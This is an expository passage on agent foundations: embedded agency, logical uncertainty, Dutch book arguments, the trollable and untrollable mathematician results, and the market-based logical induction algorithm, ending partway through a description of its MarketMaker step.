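# Logical induction and learning-theoretic agent foundations: how a bounded reasoner inside the world can learn and act

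## The problem: reasoning from inside the world with limited computation

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it takes for an agent to form good beliefs and make good decisions. Its usual starting point is Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be. It revises those probabilities by Bayes' theorem as observations come in, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. No physical agent can do this, because the calculations would never end and the agent's hypotheses would have to include complete descriptions of a world that contains the agent itself.

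Researchers have sought a theory that such an agent could satisfy in two connected bodies of work. Logical induction deals with beliefs about mathematical facts that a reasoner has not had time to work out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Learning-theoretic agent foundations builds on machine-learning theory, in which researchers prove how much an agent loses through its ignorance, and aims to extend such proofs to agents much smaller than their world.

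### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

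Embedded agency is the situation of an agent, such as Emmy, who is part of the world she wants to change. She has no controller for acting on it from outside, and the action she will take is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than her surroundings and cannot store an exact model of them. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and other things can copy, predict or break her.

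A good theory exists for agents like Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that gives every computable environment some prior weight, with more weight for environments that short programs generate, and then maximises expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is more powerful than any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI does well *because* it is bigger than its environment, which Emmy never is. They accept that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory can explain a phenomenon without being practical.

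They split Emmy's predicament into four problems and warn that the four overlap:

- Decision theory: what does it mean to choose the best action when the agent will take only one, and cannot treat the world as a function of its choice?
- Embedded world-models: how can an agent hold a useful model of a world that is much larger than itself and has the agent inside it?
- Robust delegation: how can an agent build, or grow into, a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals?
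- Subsystem alignment: how can an agent keep its own parts, including search processes it starts by accident, from working against it?

Behind much of this lie two assumptions of Bayesian theory, logical omniscience and realizability. Alexei meets both of them and Emmy meets neither.

### Logical omniscience and a digit of π

A reasoner is logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, shows how far people are from logical omniscience by asking for the $10^{100}$th digit of π. The definition of π determines this digit, but nobody has the computing power to find it. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, which seems sensible.

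The probability axioms rule out that 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point in *Logical Induction* with an earlier digit, the 87,653rd. Let $\phi$ be the claim that this digit is a 7. By the axioms, if $A$ implies $B$ then $P(A) \le P(B)$. If $\phi$ is true, arithmetic proves it, and so also proves that $1+1=2$ implies $\phi$. Then $P(\phi)$ is at least $P(1+1=2)$, which is 1. If $\phi$ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives $P(\phi)=0$. The axioms therefore require the reasoner to assign $\phi$ the correct probability, 0 or 1, before it has computed the digit.

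Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts of this kind, which follow from what a reasoner already knows but which it has not had time to compute or prove. It differs from uncertainty about a hidden coin, which the reasoner can resolve only by looking. Bayes' theorem describes how beliefs should change after an observation, but not how they should change when a reasoner only thinks for longer. I. J. Good had recognised this gap in the theory by 1950. Mathematicians nevertheless handle questions of logical uncertainty quite well. As Yuan notes, before running any test they can give a large number $N$ a probability of $1/\ln N$ of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near $10^{100}$.

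One might still treat the omniscient assignment as an ideal and ask a computer to store it. That turns out to be impossible as soon as the subject includes arithmetic. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, use the standard definition. An assignment $P$ of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* over a theory $T$ if

1. $P(\phi)=1$ for every theorem $\phi$ of $T$, and
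2. $P(\phi \lor \psi)=P(\phi)+P(\psi)$ whenever $T$ proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are not both true.

The step-by-step record of a finished computation amounts to a proof of its output. A coherent $P$ therefore assigns probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts. It can assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that $T$ neither proves nor disproves. If $T$ is Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers), one such sentence is the claim that those axioms are consistent.

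Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment is coherent over Peano arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute a coherent $P$ to any desired accuracy, and take a list of all the sentences of the language. Either the first sentence or its negation has positive probability, so the program can compute both probabilities more and more accurately until one is definitely above zero, and keep that sentence. For each later sentence, it can find a version, plain or negated, whose conjunction with the sentences already kept has positive probability, and keep that too. The kept sentences can never contradict one another or the axioms, because a coherent $P$ gives every contradiction probability zero. They also include either each sentence of the language or its negation. The program would thus generate a complete and consistent extension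 of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

Mercier and colleagues construct coherent assignments that meet the weaker standard of being computable in the limit, meaning that a program prints a series of guesses for each sentence and the guesses converge. But nobody can tell at any finite stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low, and Mercier and colleagues judge such an assignment useless to finite beings. The problem gets much worse if we also require, as seems natural, the probability that *every* number has some property to equal the limit of the probabilities that the first $n$ numbers have it. Then $P$ has to give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, and no formula of arithmetic can even define it.

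Convergence is also too weak a requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a program could assign arbitrary probabilities to a claim until it finds a proof, then jump to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. A reasoner should assign sensible probabilities before it finds a proof. For example, before running a program $f$ on the input 7, it should already recognize that "$f(7)=0$" and "$f(7)=1$" exclude each other, and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1.

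### The Dutch book argument

The best-known reason to keep the axioms, even if they are impossible to satisfy, is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents it, the argument treats a degree of belief as a price. An agent who believes a claim to degree $q$ should be willing to buy or sell, for $q$ dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who believes a sentence and its negation each to degree 0.51 will pay 1.02 dollars for two tickets that together are certain to pay exactly one dollar.

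Any set of prices that violates the axioms is open to a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that prices that obey the axioms are not, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. The conclusion is that rational degrees of belief obey the axioms.

The same standard applies to bets on the digits of π. Say an agent sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a bookie who has computed it can buy the ticket and collect the dollar, so the agent was certain to lose. To be safe from every such bookie, the agent would have to price every logical truth at a full dollar, which again requires logical omniscience. For reasoners with limited computation, this seems to be a fault in the standard.

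The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt. Someone with no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth seems more reasonable giving it probability one half than being certain of it, even though one half exposes them to a sure betting loss. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker test. Logical induction provides one by counting only the bets that an efficient program could find.

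### Realizability and regret

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. An embedded agent is unlikely to satisfy it, because an exact hypothesis about its world would have to contain an exact description of the agent, including its hypotheses. Sometimes no correct hypothesis is possible, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example of a mapmaker who must draw the route of an unfinished road while the builders read each map and build the road to prove it wrong.

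Suppose, for example, that a reasoner is sure a coin lands heads either 40% or 70% of the time and starts with even odds between the two, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis by $0.4/0.7$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.6/0.3$, so a head and a tail together multiply them by $8/7$. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 for the 40% hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, they are about $10^{29}$ to 1. The reasoner is now practically certain of something false, and more data will make it more certain.

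If the hypotheses put the chance of heads at 40% and 60%, the reasoner fails in a different way on the same fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds wander at random, so the reasoner keeps switching forever between being almost sure of one hypothesis and almost sure of the other.

Bayes' theorem still guarantees that the reasoner predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis. If a hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $\pi(h)$, the reasoner's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$. For two equally weighted coins, this bound is one bit over any number of tosses. The guarantee is of little use when the best hypothesis is bad, and Demski and Garrabrant add that the known optimality results for AIXI's *actions*, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

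Learning theory measures the quality of actions by regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy available to someone who knew the environment. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible history. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, over $T$ steps with rewards $r_t$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

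An agent learns an environment, in this sense, if its regret per step falls towards zero as $T$ grows. Suppose that before every toss, the reasoner who has settled on the 40% hypothesis can pay 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. It values the ticket at 60 cents, so it buys. The ticket is worth 50 cents, and someone who knew the coin would decline, so the reasoner's regret grows by 5 cents a toss without end. If the coin had been one of the two in the reasoner's prior, the regret per toss would have gone to zero.

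### Newcomb's problem

In the examples so far, the world responds only to what the agent does, but other things in Emmy's world may also respond to how she decides. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

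The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both yields 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box holds. The argument for taking one is that agents who do so tend to end up with more money. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they average 990,000 dollars, while agents who take both average 11,000. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is correct. The problem is awkward for learning theory because the payoff depends on the agent's policy through the prediction, and a model in which the environment responds only to actions omits this dependence. If we let $\mu$ depend on the policy in the definition of regret, a policy of taking both boxes has a regret of 979,000 dollars.

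### Which results address which failure

Both failures arise in mathematics. No computable probability assignment is coherent over arithmetic, so a computable prior over mathematical facts contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that the beliefs of a reasoner with such a prior swing wildly as it updates on proofs. *An Untrollable Mathematician* addresses this problem, in which someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push a Bayesian's beliefs up and down while telling it only truths. Logical induction addresses the problem of logical omniscience more broadly by giving up the fixed prior. Optimal estimators address it for hard computations, using tools from complexity theory, and bounded rational inductive agents extend this work from beliefs to choices.

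Infra-Bayesianism addresses the realizability problem. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can be true of a world the agent cannot describe in full. The 2026 experiments implement the theory in code, and infra-Bayesian physicalism applies it to an agent with no privileged place in its world. Tiling theorems concern self-trust, specifically when an agent has good reason to leave its way of reasoning intact in a later self whose thoughts it cannot predict.

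## Updating a fixed prior on proofs: the mathematician who can be led in circles

The most direct way to reason about unproved mathematics is to use Bayesian updating. A mathematician starts with a prior over all the ways mathematics might turn out, and conditions on each theorem when she sees a proof of it. Each of these ways is represented by a complete theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the complete theories that contain it, and conditioning on a theorem removes the theories that contain its negation.

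This covers every assignment the probability axioms allow. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that every coherent assignment comes from a probability distribution over the structures in which the axioms hold. Each such structure makes every sentence either true or false. But no computable assignment is coherent over arithmetic, so a prior that a program can compute must give some weight to sets of sentences that contradict arithmetic in ways nobody has noticed yet.

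### Proposals before 2016

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) generates complete theories at random. A simple grammar produces an endless sequence of sentences, and each one joins a list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever appears on the list. A theorem can never contradict the list, so it eventually appears and has probability 1, while a refutable sentence is never added. For any other sentence, either it or its negation eventually appears and excludes the other.

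No program can run this process exactly, because there is no general test for contradictions. Demski approximates it by sampling. To estimate the probability of a sentence $A$, a program draws sentences into a list until the list contains either $A$ or not-$A$. After each draw, it spends a fixed time looking for a contradiction and discards the new sentence if it finds one. It then records whether it reached $A$ or not-$A$, raises the time limit and starts a new list. The proportion of lists that end in $A$ converges to the right probability, because the program misses fewer and fewer contradictions. At any finite stage, the program treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find like an unprovable sentence, which is roughly how one would want it to treat an open conjecture.

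The prior is coherent, and a program can approximate it. It also gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, since that sentence might be the first one drawn. A stronger requirement is that a whole consistent theory should have positive probability, even if it has infinitely many axioms, as Peano arithmetic does. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with the first formal statement of this requirement that they know of.

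Gaifman had made a more modest proposal in 2004. As Demski summarises it, Gaifman's reasoner assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and those probabilities need to respect only deductions that use sentences in the set. This allows for people like Marin Mersenne, who believed that $2^{67}-1$ is prime. His other beliefs about multiplication implied that it is not, but nobody found its factors until 1903. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal also relaxes the axioms. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it requires $P(A)\le P(B)$ only once the reasoner has proved that $A$ implies $B$. They object that it doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof.

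Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, asked what probabilities other sentences should have, given the probabilities of a particular set of sentences. They wanted a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalisation to approach certainty that it is true, a condition that goes back to a 1964 paper by Gaifman. Their distribution meets this condition, but no program can even approximate it. A program can approximate Demski's prior, but Demski concedes that the probability it gives a generalisation does not go to 1 as the instances accumulate.

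### Generalisations that cannot all be learned

Will Sawin and Demski had found in July 2013 that this trade-off is unavoidable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known as MIRI, released their proof the next year, with a summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014). The result concerns two classes of sentence:

- A $\Pi_1$ sentence claims that every number has some property that a program can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A single counterexample would refute it.
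- A $\Pi_2$ sentence claims that for every number $x$ there is a number $y$ that stands in some checkable relation to it. The twin prime conjecture is an example: for every $x$, there is a pair of primes beyond $x$ that differ by 2. Checking cases cannot refute it, because to show that some $x$ fails one would have to search through infinitely many $y$.

Suppose a program's beliefs converge, satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and approach certainty on every true $\Pi_1$ sentence. Sawin and Demski prove that the limiting beliefs then give arbitrarily low probability to some short, true $\Pi_2$ sentences.

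A short argument shows why some true $\Pi_2$ sentences must end with low probabilities, though not why this happens to short sentences. The negation of a $\Pi_2$ sentence claims that some $x$ has no matching $y$. If the negation is true, then for one particular $x$ it is a true $\Pi_1$ sentence that no $y$ matches. The reasoner becomes certain of that sentence and therefore, by coherence, of the negation. Now suppose that every true $\Pi_2$ sentence ended with a probability of at least 1%. False negations would then end at 99% or less, while true ones end at 100%. A program could use the converging beliefs to guess at each stage which $\Pi_2$ sentences are true, and its guess for each sentence would eventually settle on the right answer. By a standard theorem of computability theory, no program can do this, even if it may revise each guess any finite number of times. The argument works for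 any other positive number in place of 1%.

Garrabrant and colleagues state that there is no computable approximation to an ideal belief state that learns all true $\Pi_1$ sentences from their instances, is coherent even in a very weak sense, and avoids extreme probabilities for claims that nobody can prove or refute. They keep computability in their own theory and accept that there are some true generalisations of which a logical inductor will never become certain.

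### A troll who tells only the truth

Sawin and Demski's result is about the limit that beliefs converge to, but if a mathematician conditions a computable prior on proofs, her beliefs may never converge. Demski showed this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, published by May 2016. Someone who chooses which theorems to show her can drive her probability for an undecided sentence up and down as often as they like, without telling her anything false.

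Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to a sentence $A$ and to an unrelated sentence $B$, which is a theorem, though she does not know it. She then has four equally likely cases, depending on which of $A$ and $B$ are true. The troll proves to her that $A$ implies $B$, which is provable because anything implies a theorem. This rules out the case where $A$ is true and $B$ is false. $A$ holds in only one of the three remaining cases, so $P(A)$ drops to 1/3.

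Next, the troll picks another theorem $C$, to which the mathematician also gives probability 1/2, independently of the rest, and proves that not-$A$ implies $C$. This removes half of the 2/3 probability the mathematician had on not-$A$, leaving 1/3 on each side, so $P(A)$ is 1/2 again after renormalizing. The troll can repeat this forever with new theorems.

It gets worse if the troll pushes in one direction for a while. Each theorem of the form "$A$ implies $B$" halves the odds on $A$, so after $k$ of them in a row

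$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+2^k}.$$

Ten theorems take the mathematician from 1/2 to 1/1025, and ten of the opposite kind bring her back.

Each of her updates is defensible on its own. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns that the axiom of choice implies this may well come to doubt the axiom. The trouble in the case of $A$ and $B$ is that the troll leaves out the proof of $B$. If the troll gave it, the remaining cases would be "$A$ and $B$" and "not-$A$ and $B$", and $P(A)$ would immediately return to 1/2.

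The example assumes a convenient stock of independent theorems. Demski's post proves that the troll can always find something just as good. In the simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, the mathematician conditions on each theorem she sees, and her probability assignment $P$ meets three conditions:

1. It is computable.
2. It is propositionally coherent, meaning that it respects every logical relation that truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" can reveal.
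3. It is weakly non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 0.

Then for any sentence $x$ with $0<P(x)<1$, the troll can push $P(x)$ as close to 0 or 1 as it wants by proving a suitable sequence of theorems of Peano arithmetic.

To lower $P(x)$, the troll needs a theorem $t$ with $P(t\mid x)\le 1/2$. Suppose there were none. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 given $x$, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could tell theorems from refutable sentences just by computing $P$ and comparing the result with 1/2. But logicians have proved that no program which always gives an answer can separate these two sets. So a suitable $t$ exists, and the troll can find it by listing the theorems of arithmetic one by one and computing $P(t\mid x)$ for each. The troll then shows her the theorem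 $x\to t$, after which her odds on $x$ are

$$\frac{P(x\mid x\to t)}{P(\neg x\mid x\to t)}=\frac{P(x\wedge t)}{P(\neg x)}\le\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\neg x)}.$$

Her new beliefs satisfy the same three conditions, so the troll can repeat the trick. To raise $P(x)$, the troll uses not-$x$ in place of $x$.

Demski had proposed a different update, in which a mathematician who sees a proof of $t$ conditions on the sentence "$t$ is provable". He reasoned that she should respond to a proof in the way her earlier self would have endorsed. Her beliefs are coherent with a logic of provability called GLS, and because a program can decide what follows in GLS, a computable prior of this kind exists. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a troll can still manipulate her probabilities under this update. The troll can lower her probability for $x$ if she gives "$x$ is not refutable" a probability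 strictly between 0 and 1, and can raise it if she gives "$x$ is provable" a probability in that range.

In this setting, Demski also proves that the troll can succeed without controlling everything the mathematician sees. It can insert extra theorems into any stream of proofs to make her beliefs about some sentences swing forever, coming closer and closer to both 0 and 1. The troll can also mislead her badly about sentences that someone will later prove or refute, which may matter more, since arithmetic never decides the sentences on which her beliefs swing forever. Demski mainly worries that she might do this to herself, without a troll, by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

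Someone at MIRI suggested to him that the mathematician goes wrong by ignoring the source of her information. A person who sees ten red balls from a ball pit should conclude much less about the pit if a friend picked them out because they were red. Learning to predict the troll might therefore protect her. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argued that it would not, and pointed out that even a weak troll, whose theorems each shift the odds only slightly, can mislead her. If each theorem reduces the odds by a tenth, 66 theorems reduce even odds to below 1 in 1,000. By June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he had come to regard coherence with GLS as a highly questionable model of bounded rationality.

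### Conditioning on the announcement

Sam Eisenstat found a way to prevent trolling while keeping Bayesian updating, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. The construction draws sentences one at a time from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence a positive weight, and rejects any that truth tables alone show to contradict the earlier ones. The probability of a sentence is again the chance that it appears anywhere in the resulting infinite sequence. A program can check truth tables, so it can compute these probabilities to any accuracy. So far, this is Demski's 2012 prior with a weaker test for contradictions. It meets all three conditions of the trolling theorem, and a mathematician who conditioned it on theorems in the usual way would be as easy to troll as any other.

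Eisenstat proposed treating the sequence as the order in which the mathematician sees theorems. When the $n$th theorem she sees is $t$, she conditions on "the $n$th sentence in the sequence is $t$" instead of "$t$ is somewhere in the sequence".

Suppose the troll proves $A\to B$. Every sequence that contains not-$A$ also contains $A\to B$ somewhere, but a sequence that contains $A$ contains $A\to B$ only if it also contains $B$. Learning that $A\to B$ is somewhere in the sequence therefore lowers the probability of $A$, and further theorems of this kind compound the effect. The $n$th sentence, by contrast, comes from a draw that depends only on $\mu$ and the sentences before it. After conditioning on that sentence, the mathematician expects more draws from $\mu$, excluding whatever the announcements so far have ruled out.

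Her probability for $A$ is now the chance that $A$ wins a race against all the sentences that would rule it out. After she hears $A\to B$, the sentence not-$B$ joins the rivals of $A$, because it would now refute $A$. The troll can thus still lower $P(A)$ by adding rivals. But however many there are, $A$ has a chance of at least $\mu(A)$ of being the very next sentence, and the same goes for not-$A$. As long as the announcements have not settled $A$, her probability after $n$ of them satisfies

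$$\mu(A)\le P_n(A)\le 1-\mu(\neg A).$$

If $\mu$ gives 1% each to $A$ and not-$A$, no choice of theorems can push her outside the range from 1% to 99%.

Her probability for $A$ also converges, though these bounds alone would allow it to swing between 1% and 99% forever. Suppose the announcements never settle $A$, and choose a finite set $\Phi$ of sentences, including $A$, such that the weight of $\mu$ outside $\Phi$ is less than $\mu(A)\cdot\varepsilon/2$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. Then the chance that a sentence from outside $\Phi$ comes up before the race is over is less than $\varepsilon/2$, so her probability for $A$ depends almost entirely on how the sentences in $\Phi$ are related to one another. If $\Phi$ has $m$ members, they have at most $2^m$ combinations of truth values. An announcement can eliminate combinations but never bring one back, so the eliminations eventually stop,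 and from then on $P(A)$ barely moves. The troll can keep proving that $A$ implies new sentences, but these all lie outside $\Phi$ and hardly affect $P(A)$. A large enough $\Phi$ makes the remaining movement as small as one likes.

So her limiting beliefs depend only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order. If she eventually hears every theorem of Peano arithmetic, those beliefs are fully coherent over it, even though the prior itself encodes only the rules of truth tables.

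This protection is weak for most sentences, however. The weights in $\mu$ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more. For nearly all the others, the bounds allow any probability from almost 0 to almost 1, and the troll can cause large swings for a long time before they die out. The mathematician also never learns how her theorems are chosen. After a thousand theorems that a troll has picked to discredit $A$, she still expects the next one to be a random draw from $\mu$. If $A$ is a true generalisation that arithmetic cannot prove, checking instances will never raise her probability for $A$ above $1-\mu(\neg A)$, the sacrifice that Sawin and Demski's theorem leads one to expect.

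She is also poor at learning from experience. If nine out of ten sentences of some kind have turned out true, nothing in the construction moves her towards 90% for the next one, because only consistency links one draw to another. Shortly before logical induction appeared, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* listed learning such frequencies as one of two abilities a good reasoner needs. The other was recognising, before running a program, that two claims about its output exclude each other. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* pursued that goal with a variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs instead of random sentences. MIRI's researchers had achieved each ability separately but found it hard to combine them. Logical inductors have both, and their beliefs also converge, but they do not work by conditioning a fixed prior on proofs.

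## The logical induction algorithm: a market that prices sentences

Logical induction replaces the prior over complete theories with a market. Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price on day $n$ is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. Programs called traders bet against mistakes in the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues count the prices as reasonable if no efficient trader can make unlimited money from them at limited risk, and they give an algorithm that produces such prices.

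MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes a reasoner who watches a community of mathematicians and programmers and, while waiting for proofs, guesses which claims will turn out to be true. Formally, that community is a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing finite set of proved sentences, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq D_3\subseteq\cdots$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic provable in at most $n$ characters.

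### Prices and orders

On day $n$, the reasoner writes down a finite list $P_n$ of sentences and their prices, which are fractions between 0 and 1. Any sentence not on the list has price 0. The list has to be explicit because the theory distinguishes what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people already know that $1+1+1+1$ is even, but they would have to count a long row of ones to tell whether its sum is even.

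Each day, a trader submits an order, which is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into numbers of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. A trader may sell shares it does not own, but it then owes a dollar per share if the sentence is true.

For example, a trader's order for day 5 might be to buy $P_5(\neg\neg\phi)-P_5(\phi)$ shares of $\phi$ and sell the same number of shares of $\neg\neg\phi$. The two sentences are equivalent, so any gap between their prices is a mistake. If $\phi$ costs 40 cents and $\neg\neg\phi$ costs 55, the trader buys 0.15 shares of $\phi$ and sells 0.15 shares of $\neg\neg\phi$. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps 2.25 cents. If $\phi$ is more expensive, the number of shares is negative, so the trader sells $\phi$ and buys $\neg\neg\phi$.

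Let $\xi_i$ be the number of shares of $\phi_i$ that the order $T_n$ buys. Each share earns what it pays out minus what it cost, so the gain is

$$W(T_n)=\sum_i \xi_i\,\bigl(W(\phi_i)-P_n(\phi_i)\bigr),$$

where $W(\phi_i)$ is 1 if $\phi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false.

Traders build their formulas from prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and the operation $1/\max(1,x)$, which never divides by zero. These operations are continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write its formula for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

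### Worlds that are still plausible

On most days, nobody knows what a trader's shares will pay, because some sentences have not yet been proved or disproved and others are undecidable in arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings separately in every world that is still plausible. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if every sentence in $D_n$ is true in it and it respects the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not".

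A plausible world may be mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which $123\times456$ is not 56,088 remains plausible until the deductive process rules it out. The definition allows such worlds by design, because a program can check truth tables but cannot, in general, check consistency with arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which "$1+1=2$" costs 90 cents, "$1+1\neq2$" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "$1+1=2$", sells three of "$1+1\neq2$" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it has spent $2.47. Its net worth then depends on the world:

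| World | Shares pay | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| $1+1=2$, Goldbach true | $3 | +$0.53 |
| $1+1=2$, Goldbach false | $4 | +$1.53 |
| $1+1\neq2$, Goldbach true | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| $1+1\neq2$, Goldbach false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Until the deductive process proves that $1+1=2$, all four worlds are plausible and the trader might be down by as much as $6.47. The proof eliminates the worlds where $1+1\neq2$. From then on, the trader is guaranteed a gain of at least 53 cents, even though Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

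### The logical induction criterion

A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how far its net worth can fall but none to how high it can rise. In symbols, the set

$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

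Suppose the market prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has never had more than about 10 dollars at risk, and it gains 50 cents every day after that, forever, so it exploits the market. Now suppose the trader instead buys a daily share, also at 50 cents, in the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. The trader does not exploit the market in this case, because although its gains are unlimited in worlds where the claim is true, its losses are also unlimited in worlds where the claim is false.

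A trader can also exploit the market without owning a share that pays out. Suppose the deductive process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$", although arithmetic can prove neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. At least one of the sentences is true in each plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

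The criterion is weaker than the ordinary Dutch book test, which a reasoner fails through a single sure loss. As Yuan describes it, an efficiently computable bookie can't win arbitrarily large amounts without risking arbitrarily large amounts. The agent who sold a ticket on the 87,653rd digit of π too cheaply does not violate the criterion through that loss, or through any finite number of similar losses. A market with absurd prices for its first million days can still be a logical inductor. A market violates the criterion only if some efficient method of finding its mistakes keeps working forever.

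In one respect, though, the criterion is stricter than the Dutch book test. A Dutch book has to make money whatever happens, but a trader can exploit the market by risking a limited amount for a chance of unlimited gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm around only two of these: a program can run it, and traders cannot exploit it in practice. They then proved that ten of the others follow.

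### Why orders must be continuous

The reasoner must find prices that withstand traders whose orders depend on those same prices. This would sometimes be impossible if orders could jump as the price changed. Arithmetic can express a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could then buy one share of $\chi$ if the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. At a price of 49 cents, $\chi$ is true and the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, $\chi$ is false and the trader gains the 50 cents from selling a worthless share. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every price, and can repeat this on other days with new sentences of this kind.

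A continuous trader has to change sides gradually. It might buy one share at 49 cents or below, buy less and less as the price rises towards 50, do nothing at exactly 50, and sell more and more between 50 and 51. The interval over which it switches from buying to selling can be arbitrarily narrow, but it always contains a price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as meaning that the trader can see prices only to finite precision.

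### MarketMaker: prices at which an order gains almost nothing

The algorithm has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes a single order for day $n$ and the prices from earlier days, then finds prices for day $n$ at which the order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Suppose two traders are interested in a sentence $\phi$, and write $p$ for its price. Trader A buys one share if the price is below 0.6, and less above that, until it stops buying at 0.7. Trader B sells nothing below 0.5, then offers more as the price rises, up to half a share at 0.6 and above:

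$$a(p)=\begin{cases}1 & p\le 0.6\\ 10\,(0.7-p) & 0.6\le p\le 0.7\\ 0 & p\ge 0.7\end{cases}\qquad b(p)=\begin{cases}0 & p\le 0.5\\ 5\,(p-0.5) & 0.5\le p\le 0.6\\ 0.5 & p\ge 0.6\end{cases}$$

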